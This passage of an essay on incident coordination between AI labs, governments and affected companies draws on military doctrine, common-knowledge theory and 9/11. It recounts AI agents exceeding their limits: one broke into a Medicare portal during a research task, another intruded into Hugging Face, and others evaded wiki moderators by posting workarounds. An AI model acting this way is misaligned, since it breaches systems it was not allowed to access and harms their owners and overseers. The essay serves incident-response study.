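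Relations between the United States and China are even more distant. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said the following week that he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". Each side could use the channel to report an incident and ask the other to check its own networks. An official in either country who received such a warning would almost certainly want to verify it before acting.

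## What shared understanding means

People who trust each other can still fail to coordinate if they have different ideas of what is happening. Suppose the duty manager in the 2 a.m. case tells the official that the lab has "contained" the agent. The manager means that the agent has stopped running. The official thinks the outside company is safe and goes back to bed. Both are honest and good at their jobs, but nobody checks whether the agent left anything behind.

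For the U.S. Army, shared understanding means that commanders, staffs and partners have similar ideas about the situation, the purpose of the operation, the problems in the way and how to approach them. Some of this understanding comes from soldiers' common training. Commanders and staffs build the rest through discussion, in which juniors should feel free to contradict their superiors.

The Army calls shared understanding perishable. Two people who agreed at midnight may disagree by 2 a.m. because the situation has changed and only one of them has heard. The Army also doesn't expect everyone to believe exactly the same things. Commanders at each level see the situation slightly differently, and the Army thinks agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on how to achieve it. It gives no rule for how much difference is too much, but a reasonable test is whether the differences would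 lead people to make conflicting decisions.

### Checking understanding by restating it

Asking "Does everyone understand?" is a poor check, as the story of the brigade commander in Afghanistan shows. A better check is for subordinates to restate the aim in their own words, as Sherman did in his 1864 reply to Grant. Besides sending the plan Grant had asked for, he wrote that all the Union armies would converge on a common centre and that he would not let side issues draw him away from his part.

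Sherman's promise to keep Johnston's Confederates busy went beyond restating Grant's order, since nothing like it appears in the part of Grant's letter that the Army quotes. A subordinate who only repeats an order may have memorised it without understanding it. Sherman spelled out what the order implied, so Grant could check his understanding of the campaign and correct any mistake before it began.

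Grant and Sherman had six days for this exchange and had already fought together for two years. On the telephone, the same check can take seconds. If the official asks, "So the company's network is clean?", the duty manager will say that nobody knows yet. The Army prefers commanders to explain their intent in person because listeners can then clear up doubts at once.

### Four ideas that people confuse

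Several related ideas often pass for shared understanding:

- **A common operational picture** is a single display or report of relevant facts that several parties can consult, such as a map of a fire showing where each crew is.
- **Situation awareness** is one person's grasp of events. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.
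- **Shared mental models** are similar ideas among the members of a team about how their task, their equipment and the team itself work. People mostly form them beforehand, and use them to predict what the others will do.
- **Common knowledge** is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

Any of these can exist without the others. The manager and the evaluator could read the same log and disagree about whether it shows a runaway agent or a customer's security test. They could also both understand the log correctly without either knowing that the other does. A team can also share an incorrect mental model.

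Delegated initiative draws on all four but requires none of them in full. Separate decisions have to fit together, so people need compatible views of the situation and the aim, and a fair idea of what the others believe and are likely to do.

### The same facts with different meanings

Emergency services have put much effort into building a common operational picture, which the US government's National Incident Management System describes as a way for people on and off the scene to have the same information. Wolbers and Boersma, in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (2013), call this the "information warehouse" view and argue that it overlooks how differently professionals interpret the same information. They observed ten Dutch exercises in which police, fire, medical and municipal officers met in a field command centre, and interviewed eight of the officers afterwards.

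In one exercise, a ship leaked toxic gas condensate near a grounded fishing boat full of injured tourists. The officers all knew about the leak and the wind. The fire officer arranged for a fireboat to put up a screen of water and concluded that there was now enough time. The medical officer, whose crews were on the fishing boat, worried about what would happen when the screen stopped. She wanted everyone off at once, without the usual sorting of the wounded, and expected at least 60 casualties to reach the harbour together. She would need other services' help there, but the meeting had concentrated on the rescue.

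In another exercise, a gunman was holding a class of 27 pupils. The medical officer asked how old they were, and the field commander answered that they were high school students. The medical officer objected that it made a lot of difference whether they were 12 or 17, but let the matter drop when the discussion returned to how many were in the building. The police needed to know the number, but the ages would decide which hospitals could treat the victims, because younger children need different doses and a paediatrician.

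A disagreement can go unnoticed even when it concerns a simple number. In a gas leak exercise, a fire officer wanted to clear everyone within 500 metres because he or she had seen debris fly a long way after an explosion in Amsterdam. The police could not seal off an area that large, which contained a railway and many side roads. The Amsterdam explosion had also happened on much more open ground, with no buildings to block the debris. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives estimated that the damage would reach only 25 to 50 metres, and the team settled on 100 metres.

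Wolbers and Boersma chose these three cases because they showed the differences clearly, so they are not evidence of how common such misunderstandings are. The officers also knew that nobody would die if they got it wrong. But official reports on real incidents describe similar trouble. At a large heath fire in 2010, for example, Dutch police and fire officers struggled to agree on whether and when to block a smoky highway.

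Wolbers and Boersma recommend that officers take time in these meetings to explain what a fact means for their own work. Psych Safety's *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams* summarises a study suggesting that this need not slow the response much. Researchers sorted what team members said into categories that included facts, interpretations and projections, which closely match Endsley's levels. The teams that trainers rated highly spent longer organising the meeting and sharing information, then decided faster. Their members more often responded to a colleague's interpretation with one of their own, rather than simply sharing more facts than the other teams.

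### Whether shared mental models help teams

Psychologists use the term "team cognition" for how a team's members organise and divide up the knowledge they need. It covers shared mental models and "transactive memory", in which members know different things and each knows whom to ask. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies. Across 3,512 teams, it found a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance, after correcting for measurement error.

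The correlation was 0.44 when researchers used someone's opinion of the team's performance and 0.31 when they used an objective measure, such as a simulation score. The objective figure is probably more reliable, because a team whose members seem to understand each other may impress the people rating it. The correlation also varied between settings, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that its true value would lie between 0.17 and 0.59 in 80 percent of them.

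Teams that think alike may also get on better and organise their work better, and these advantages alone might explain why they perform better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus tested this and found that cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6 percent of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. Shared understanding therefore seems to contribute to performance beyond these two factors, although most of the variation remains unexplained and, as with trust, a correlation does not establish a cause.

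Transactive memory was more strongly related to performance (0.44) than similar or accurate mental models were (0.32). This is encouraging for an AI crisis, because an evaluator who could never learn everything an engineer knows could still easily learn which engineer to call. But the gap may be smaller than it looked in 2010. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017). The overall effects held up, but similar mental models predicted performance better than before.

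These studies covered single teams, whose members usually share a task and often a leader. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that team cognition matters most where little else, such as leadership, structure or technology, supports performance. Labs, institutes and governments have no common leader and little common structure, so they may need shared understanding more than an ordinary team does, but they have fewer chances to develop it.

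### Why messages cannot create common knowledge

Two people who understand a situation in the same way may still hesitate to act because each is unsure about the other. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990) studied this problem by ranking the ways a group can know something. The lowest level is distributed knowledge, where someone could work out a fact by combining everything the members know. At the next levels, at least one member knows the fact, then every member knows it, then every member knows that every member knows it. The highest level is common knowledge.

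A puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded that he was muddy. Bob said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes.

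Without the announcement, neither child could have worked it out. Alice knew that somebody was muddy but did not know that Bob knew it. If their father had told each child privately, that would not have helped. Similarly, in the 2 a.m. case, one conference call could achieve more than a chain of private calls that pass on the same facts, because everyone on the call knows what the others have heard.

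Messages cannot always create shared understanding. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture.

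1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot tell whether it has arrived, so A will not attack without a reply.
2. General B receives the message and sends a reply. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B will not attack without knowing that the reply got through.
3. A receives the reply and sends a confirmation. A now has to wonder whether the confirmation has arrived, because B is waiting for it.
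4. B confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every message settles one doubt and creates another.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If no message arrives, B knows nothing about the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Suppose that five delivered messages are too few but six are enough. Whoever sends the sixth message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must attack even if the sixth message is lost. Five messages would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number, so the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

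A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, but each message adds at most one more level of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses proved more generally that where messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any messages. *Common knowledge revisited* restates this result.

### How sure is sure enough

Yet people use email to arrange meetings every day, and most turn up, because they do not insist on certainty. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced certainty with a level of confidence, such as 95 percent. In their version, everyone is at least 95 percent sure of a fact, at least 95 percent sure that everyone else is, and so on. They showed that if this level is high enough, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

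How sure people need to be that others will act depends on the stakes. Suppose two people each gain 1 if both act, lose 3 if they act alone, and gain or lose nothing if they wait. If *p* is the probability that the other person will act, the expected result of acting is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is negative when *p* is below 0.75, so it makes sense for each person to act only if they are at least 75 percent sure that the other will. If acting alone lost 9 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 90 percent.

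Suppose that the generals face these stakes and that nine messengers in ten get through. They have agreed that A will send one message and attack without waiting for a reply, and that B will attack if the message arrives. A is 90 percent sure that B will attack, and B is certain that A will. Both confidence levels are above the threshold, and the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

More confirmation would make them worse off. If A waited for a reply before attacking, the risk that one general attacks alone would fall from 10 percent to 9 percent, but the chance of a joint attack would also fall, from 90 percent to 81 percent. The expected gain would drop to 0.54.

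The simpler plan works only if B believes that A will go ahead without a reply. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A will back out, B will stay in camp even though the message has arrived. If A suspects this, A will stay too. Each general needs to be confident that the other is confident, which is why Monderer and Samet's definition continues through higher levels of beliefs about beliefs. An agreed rule can supply some of that confidence, but only if each side trusts the other to follow it.

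A serious objection to this approach is that nobody may know the probabilities. Halpern notes in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that it is often hard to estimate how likely a message is to fail in the situations the generals represent. The same difficulty would arise in an AI crisis, particularly if a hostile system were interfering with communications. The calculation also applies only where acting alone does harm. The duty manager can stop a single agent whether or not anyone else acts.

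### The morning of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reconstructed the morning of the attacks almost minute by minute. Its account shows people taking the initiative with very different levels of understanding. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) managed civil air traffic, and NORAD, a joint American and Canadian military command, defended the airspace. Their hijacking procedure wrongly assumed that they could easily find the aircraft, that they had time to pass requests up through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon, and that the hijackers would not crash it on purpose.

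Air traffic managers repeatedly acted without waiting for permission. At 8.34 the FAA's Boston centre ignored procedure and began trying to reach the military directly. It got through to NORAD's northeastern sector about four minutes later, nine minutes before American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center. The military got less warning, or none, about each of the other three hijacked planes. At 9.25, while executives at FAA headquarters were discussing whether to stop take-offs nationwide, the agency's command centre in Virginia stopped them. At 9.42 Ben Sliney, the command centre's national operations manager, learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. He ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

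NORAD's officers also acted quickly. After Boston's call, General Larry Arnold told the sector's commander to launch fighters and get authority later. But nobody could tell the pilots where to go, and American 11 crashed before they took off. At 9.21 the Boston centre passed on a mistaken report that American 11 was still flying and heading towards Washington. The sector also launched fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to intercept it. Their launch order gave no location for the target, and a standard departure plan sent them east over the ocean.

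The Langley fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon just before 9.38. The sector had learned only at 9.34 that this plane was missing, and only by chance, when it contacted another FAA centre to ask about American 11. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the hijackings, so when their leader saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian missile.

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each set up their own conference call. The FAA did not join the Pentagon's call until 10.17, and its representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

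Between 10.10 and 10.15 on 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to attack a plane that seemed to be approaching Washington. It was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03. The authorisation reached the northeastern air defence sector at 10.31, but officers there did not pass it on because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should act on it. The pilots had orders only to identify aircraft. At 10.39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the instruction and, as he understood it, had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". They had shot down no aircraft, and Cheney had assumed without confirmation that his instruction had reached them.

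Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland with permission to fire at the lead pilot's discretion. Their commander had received his instructions from the White House through the Secret Service. Two groups of fighters were therefore circling the same city under different rules, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about the Andrews fighters that morning.

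### Why the landing order worked

The FAA understood more of the situation than NORAD, which depended on it for news of the hijackings and received little. By 9.34 FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking of United 93, and NORAD had fighters in the air, but neither knew both facts. Halpern and Moses would call this distributed knowledge. But the FAA's own understanding was patchy. Controllers in Indianapolis thought that American 77 had crashed and searched for it to the west while it flew east towards Washington.

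A better explanation is that the landing order required much less understanding than an order to shoot down an airliner. Sliney did not need to know which planes the hijackers had taken, or how many. Controllers and pilots landed aircraft every day and did not need to know why they were clearing the sky. If the order had proved unnecessary, it would have caused expense and delay. Before shooting down an airliner, someone had to find the right plane, be sure that hijackers controlled it and know who could authorise the attack. The officers had never trained for such an attack, and a mistake would have killed everyone on board.

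The FAA did no better than NORAD when it faced a decision that depended on other organisations. At 9.36 its Cleveland centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, and offered to call a nearby base itself. The command centre replied that people much higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, an official at headquarters still did not know whether to request fighters and reported that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never made the request. The command centre had stopped every take-off in the country on its own authority only 11 minutes before it replied to Cleveland, so the delay over fighters had more to do with the kind of decision than with the people involved.

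This suggests that organisations can safely delegate some actions before they share a detailed picture of events, provided the actions make sense on any plausible reading of them. Stopping the single agent in the 2 a.m. case is one such action. Asking a hospital to disconnect particular machines is more like the shootdown order, because the lab and the hospital would have to agree on which machines were involved and what would happen to patients.

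The Commission's evidence is a limited test of this idea. Hijackers had seized all four planes by 9.28, so the landing order stopped none of them, and nobody knows whether it prevented another attack. Better communication might not have saved Washington from United 93. The Commission estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10.13 and 10.23, and doubted that NORAD could have stopped it in time.

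The confusion over the shootdown order may even have prevented a tragedy. At about 10.30, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack on what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

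## What each party would know during an AI incident

In the 2 a.m. case, as on 11 September, different people would know different parts of what happened. The lab could see what its agent sent, and the outside company could see what arrived. The evaluator and the official would see neither until someone told them.

### The 2 a.m. case hour by hour

At 2 a.m. the duty manager has the agent's instructions, a transcript of its work and a log of its connections. The manager can use these to establish which model is running, when it first connected to the outside company and whether it is still active. The transcript also shows the responses the agent received, but not what the company uses the machine the agent accessed for, or whether a program the agent left there is still running.

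The company may not know about the incident at all, because few firms have anyone monitoring their systems on a Saturday night. Any alarm would probably show failed log-ins and odd requests from rented servers, without identifying the lab. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent. Newsday reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, guessed a frontier lab was behind it because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI did not confirm this until the following week. A company that knows less about AI would be more likely to blame an ordinary criminal.

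Suppose that each person consults a superior first, so the news travels at the slower of the two speeds:

- At 3 a.m. the evaluator hears from the duty manager. The evaluator can ring back on a known number to make sure the caller is genuine, and can compare the behaviour with earlier tests, but needs the logs to check the manager's description.
- At 4 a.m. the official hears the evaluator's version of the manager's account. The official can look up what the company does and whether anyone else has reported something similar, but cannot confirm that the lab's agent is responsible.
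- At 5 a.m. the company hears from the official. Its staff can search their own records for the addresses and times, and may know within minutes whether the agent got in.

The company can check the claim better than anyone else, but it hears about it last. For three hours the others pass on a report that one call to the company could have confirmed or corrected. If the duty manager rings the company at 2.05, the evaluator and the official may get a better-checked report, and get it sooner.

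### The Medicare breach

The manager would still have to find someone to call. OpenAI handled this badly in 2026, after one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure. It discovered a way into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

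An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some dates from the Guardian.

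| Date in Australia | Who learned or did what | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 88 |
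| 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for the first 54 days. The company found it only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted a search of billions of old training and test runs. No reporting rule could have shortened that period, because OpenAI had not noticed anything to report. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review.

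OpenAI then waited another 29 days. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the company said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response.

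The explanation is understandable, since early accounts of an intrusion are often wrong, but waiting did not prevent a mistake. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). Its later statement, which Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its credentials. The delay also left Services Australia unaware of a flaw that other intruders could have used.

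The Australian government also caused delays. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff saw it on Friday afternoon. They were right to test the claim before raising the alarm, but testing took until Tuesday. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have explained how such an agent behaves, heard four days after that. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but nobody accepted for 12 days.

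Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, also met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. Either way, a meeting between leaders is a poor substitute for a phone number that reaches the staff on duty.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and would support compulsory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that Anthropic would have given notice within days or sooner. Even a few days would be too slow for the company in the 2 a.m. case.

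### OpenAI's other published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Any case from those months that was first published in October was at least three months old. The lapse in reporting the Medicare breach was therefore not isolated.

The Hugging Face case came to light faster, largely because the victim noticed. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face made it public three days later, and OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July, 12 days after the attack began. A week after that, OpenAI revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Anyone relying on the first announcement would have underestimated the incident's scale.

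Outsiders still lacked basic facts in August. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI when the agent had first reached the internet, when staff had stopped it, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion first (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office cited reports that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations had continued both times (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). If those reports are right, someone at OpenAI could have known 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began that something was wrong, though the warnings may have looked like many others that turned out not to matter.

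In another case, agents used a German wiki as a message board. Its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Outside researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode. The moderators could see the agents' messages but had no way to learn who was running them or whom to call.

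The list of 19 depends on what OpenAI looked for and what it thought worth publishing. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that on 2 October OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency. OpenAI had decided that activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its disclosure threshold because the agents seemed to have obtained only public data. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls there, and the institute's security staff might well have wanted to know that. Other labs have also been slow to notice incidents. Anthropic, for example, did not find its January intrusion until August.

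### Why a legal deadline may come too late

Legislators have begun to set time limits for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a voluntary code of practice explains the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Time limit | Who receives the report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model |
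| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The date, why the event qualifies and a short description |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 or 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far |

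Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes it as similar to the New York law. SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

If the duty manager's lab discovered a reportable incident at 2 a.m. on Saturday, the EU code's shortest reporting deadline would fall on Monday, New York's at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and California's ordinary deadline on a Sunday two weeks later. The outside company would receive none of these reports, but even in the slowest version of the case, it has its warning by 5 a.m. on Saturday.

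The limits suit investigators, who want an accurate account that they can compare with others, and a lab needs time to prepare one. People who must act together within hours need a partial account that the sender can correct later. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop in May, treats these as separate activities. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among labs, researchers and governments.

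A shorter limit would help somewhat. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) models its proposal on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research.

 

Under the proposal, developers would define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency, which would help contain them. The summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* gives the limit as 24 hours. That is too long for the 2 a.m. case. A lab could report sooner, but its lawyers may come to treat the deadline as permission to wait.

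The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so California would probably not have required a report, and a report to California would not have helped the Australian government. The time limits run from when the developer discovers the incident or decides that one has occurred, so the 54 days before OpenAI noticed would not have counted towards them.

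### A common vocabulary

People on a hurried call also need to mean the same thing by "incident". In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). They use "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's preferred term, where most other governments would write "AI".

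They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

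These definitions would help afterwards, when investigators know the cause, but they are harder to apply at 2 a.m. during the incident. The event is probably a control incident if the agent strayed during an ordinary task or is working against the people responsible for it, but probably not if a customer deliberately sent it into the company's computers, because then someone instructed it. The duty manager does not know which of these happened. The company needs the same warning in every case, so the lab should not wait to classify the event before calling anyone.

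The agencies also distinguish between control incidents, which originate in an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. A single intrusion can therefore be a control incident to the lab and a cybersecurity incident to the company, and the two may report it to different offices under different names. An official who receives both reports needs to recognise that they describe the same event.

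Labs do not yet share a scale for incident severity. The agencies advise labs to establish their own severity scoring and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. For now, a "level 3" at one lab may be a "level 1" at another. Instead of giving only a level, it would be safer for the manager to tell the evaluator that the agent has entered one outside company's systems, has read files and is no longer running.

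All ten practices are voluntary, including those on coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but note that they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Some of the advice would help during an incident. The agencies recommend that labs run drills, build ways to stop agents quickly and create channels for outsiders to report trouble, which the German wiki's moderators could have used.

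The guidance also urges executives to learn the risks and then become more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Involving executives is sensible for restarts, when there is time to think, but requiring it for every stop would bring back the delay that delegation is meant to remove. A lab can let the duty manager stop an agent and reserve the decision to restart it for an executive.

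### Reasons for withholding information

Labs have some good reasons to say less than they know. Details of an unrepaired flaw would help criminals, so OpenAI was right not to publish the way into the Medicare portal before Services Australia could close it. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from the agency that has to make the repair. If an AI agent may be reading the company's email, the duty manager should give any warning by phone.

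Commercial secrecy matters because an agent's transcript may contain a customer's data or reveal how the lab trains its models. The lab may have promised the customer confidentiality, and the customer may have done nothing wrong. The outside company can still search its own records without the transcript or the customer's name. The evaluator needs to see more, and the lab can agree to the terms of access in advance.

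Liability is a more serious deterrent. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that, based on facts already public, the company "may have violated State and federal law", and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that anything in an early disclosure might become evidence. Silence has consequences too. The Australian government set up a task force after the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had to apologise for the delay as well as the intrusion. But those consequences come later, and may never come if nobody finds out, so a lawyer consulted during an incident will probably still advise waiting.

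False alarms waste time and make people less attentive to the next warning. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. If a lab reported every failed attempt by every agent, recipients would get more reports than they could read. Apollo Research says incidents are hard to define because a definition that is too narrow misses threats, one that is too wide creates needless work, and one that is too complicated takes too long to apply.

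A single warning call to a single company is usually worth making. Suppose checking the records costs the company $2,000 in staff time, and a few hours' delay in responding to a real intrusion would cost it $200,000. Calling is then justified whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 1 percent. In practice the threshold should be higher, because repeated false alarms make people pay less attention, but the duty manager's evidence is strong enough to put the chance well above it. A public announcement, or a request that a hospital disconnect its machines, would need much better evidence.

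Governments withhold information as well. The documents released in Australia show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials may also have intelligence they cannot share with a lab. They can sometimes ask the lab to take a practical step without revealing the source, such as checking for connections to a particular address.

### The minimum each party needs

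Nobody needs the whole story to take a sensible first step. What each person needs depends on the decision that person has to make:

- The outside company needs the times, the network addresses involved, what the lab saw the agent do, whether the agent is still running, and a number that someone will answer. It can start searching without knowing which model was involved or why it misbehaved.
- The duty manager needs to hear from the company whether the activity stopped when the agent did, whether anything remains on its machines, and whether anyone's safety depends on them.
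- The evaluator needs the model's version, which safeguards were on, and the raw record of the agent's actions. A summary could repeat the agent's own mistaken account of what it was doing.
- The official needs to know what kind of organisation the agent entered, whether there may be other victims, what the company has confirmed, and when the next report will come.

Every message should also separate what the sender has checked from what it has not. The content of OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly good. It explained how the agent had got in, identified the affected page and offered evidence. Its main faults were that it came 29 days late and went to the wrong inbox. But it also gave a reassurance about credentials that turned out to be wrong. Saying "we have not finished checking" would have been more useful, because Services Australia could then have changed its passwords as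 a precaution.

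## Whether all three conditions are necessary

Nobody in the 2 a.m. case fully meets all three conditions. The duty manager has never practised weighing harm to hospitals, the official has reasons to doubt the lab, and the outside company may not know that anything is wrong. If people had to meet all three in full before acting on delegated authority, everyone would have to wait for a superior. But the superiors also fall short, and waiting does harm too.

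### Two answers in one manual

The U.S. Army states that effective decentralised execution "is not possible without" shared understanding, and that mission command "requires" competent forces and mutual trust. Taken literally, these statements mean that a commander who lacks any one of the three should not delegate at all.

A few pages earlier, the Army treats the same conditions as matters of degree. It tells commanders to give subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable risk allows, and to keep adjusting it. The right amount depends on training, trust and shared understanding, as well as on how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is and how closely units have to coordinate. On this view, a commander with a poorly trained unit tightens control but does not abandon mission command.

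The level of control can also change within a single operation. When helicopters carry troops into an attack, the Army wants detailed orders for the flight and landing because they need exact timing. The plan for fighting on the ground needs less detail. Even under tight control, subordinates must use their initiative when their orders stop making sense.

The Army's advice on new teams fits the second view better. Commanders should assume basic trust in a new team's competence, but they cannot assume shared understanding, probably because common training gives strangers the same skills but not the same knowledge of the current situation.

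The two views are compatible if "not possible" means that people need some minimum of shared understanding, and that more is better beyond that minimum. Someone who has no idea of the aim can serve it only by luck. The Army thinks its common doctrine gives even hastily assembled units enough shared understanding to work together. But how much people need varies greatly with the decision, and the order to land every aircraft on 11 September required very little.

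### A model of when to delegate

Economists have studied delegation as a trade-off. In work that began in the 1970s, Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a superior should give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. He concluded that the superior should allow a limited range of decisions and widen it as their aims become more alike.

In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared delegating a decision with the common alternative of asking the subordinate for information and then deciding oneself. Delegating gives up some control, but a superior who keeps the decision loses some information, because a subordinate with different aims has a reason to slant what they report. Dessein found that delegating is better unless the superior's and subordinate's aims differ a lot compared with how much the superior doesn't know.

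In 2008 Ricardo Alonso, Dessein and Niko Matouschek examined a company with two divisions whose decisions have to fit together. They found that the division managers can do better than head office by deciding for themselves, however important coordination is, provided they care enough about each other's results.

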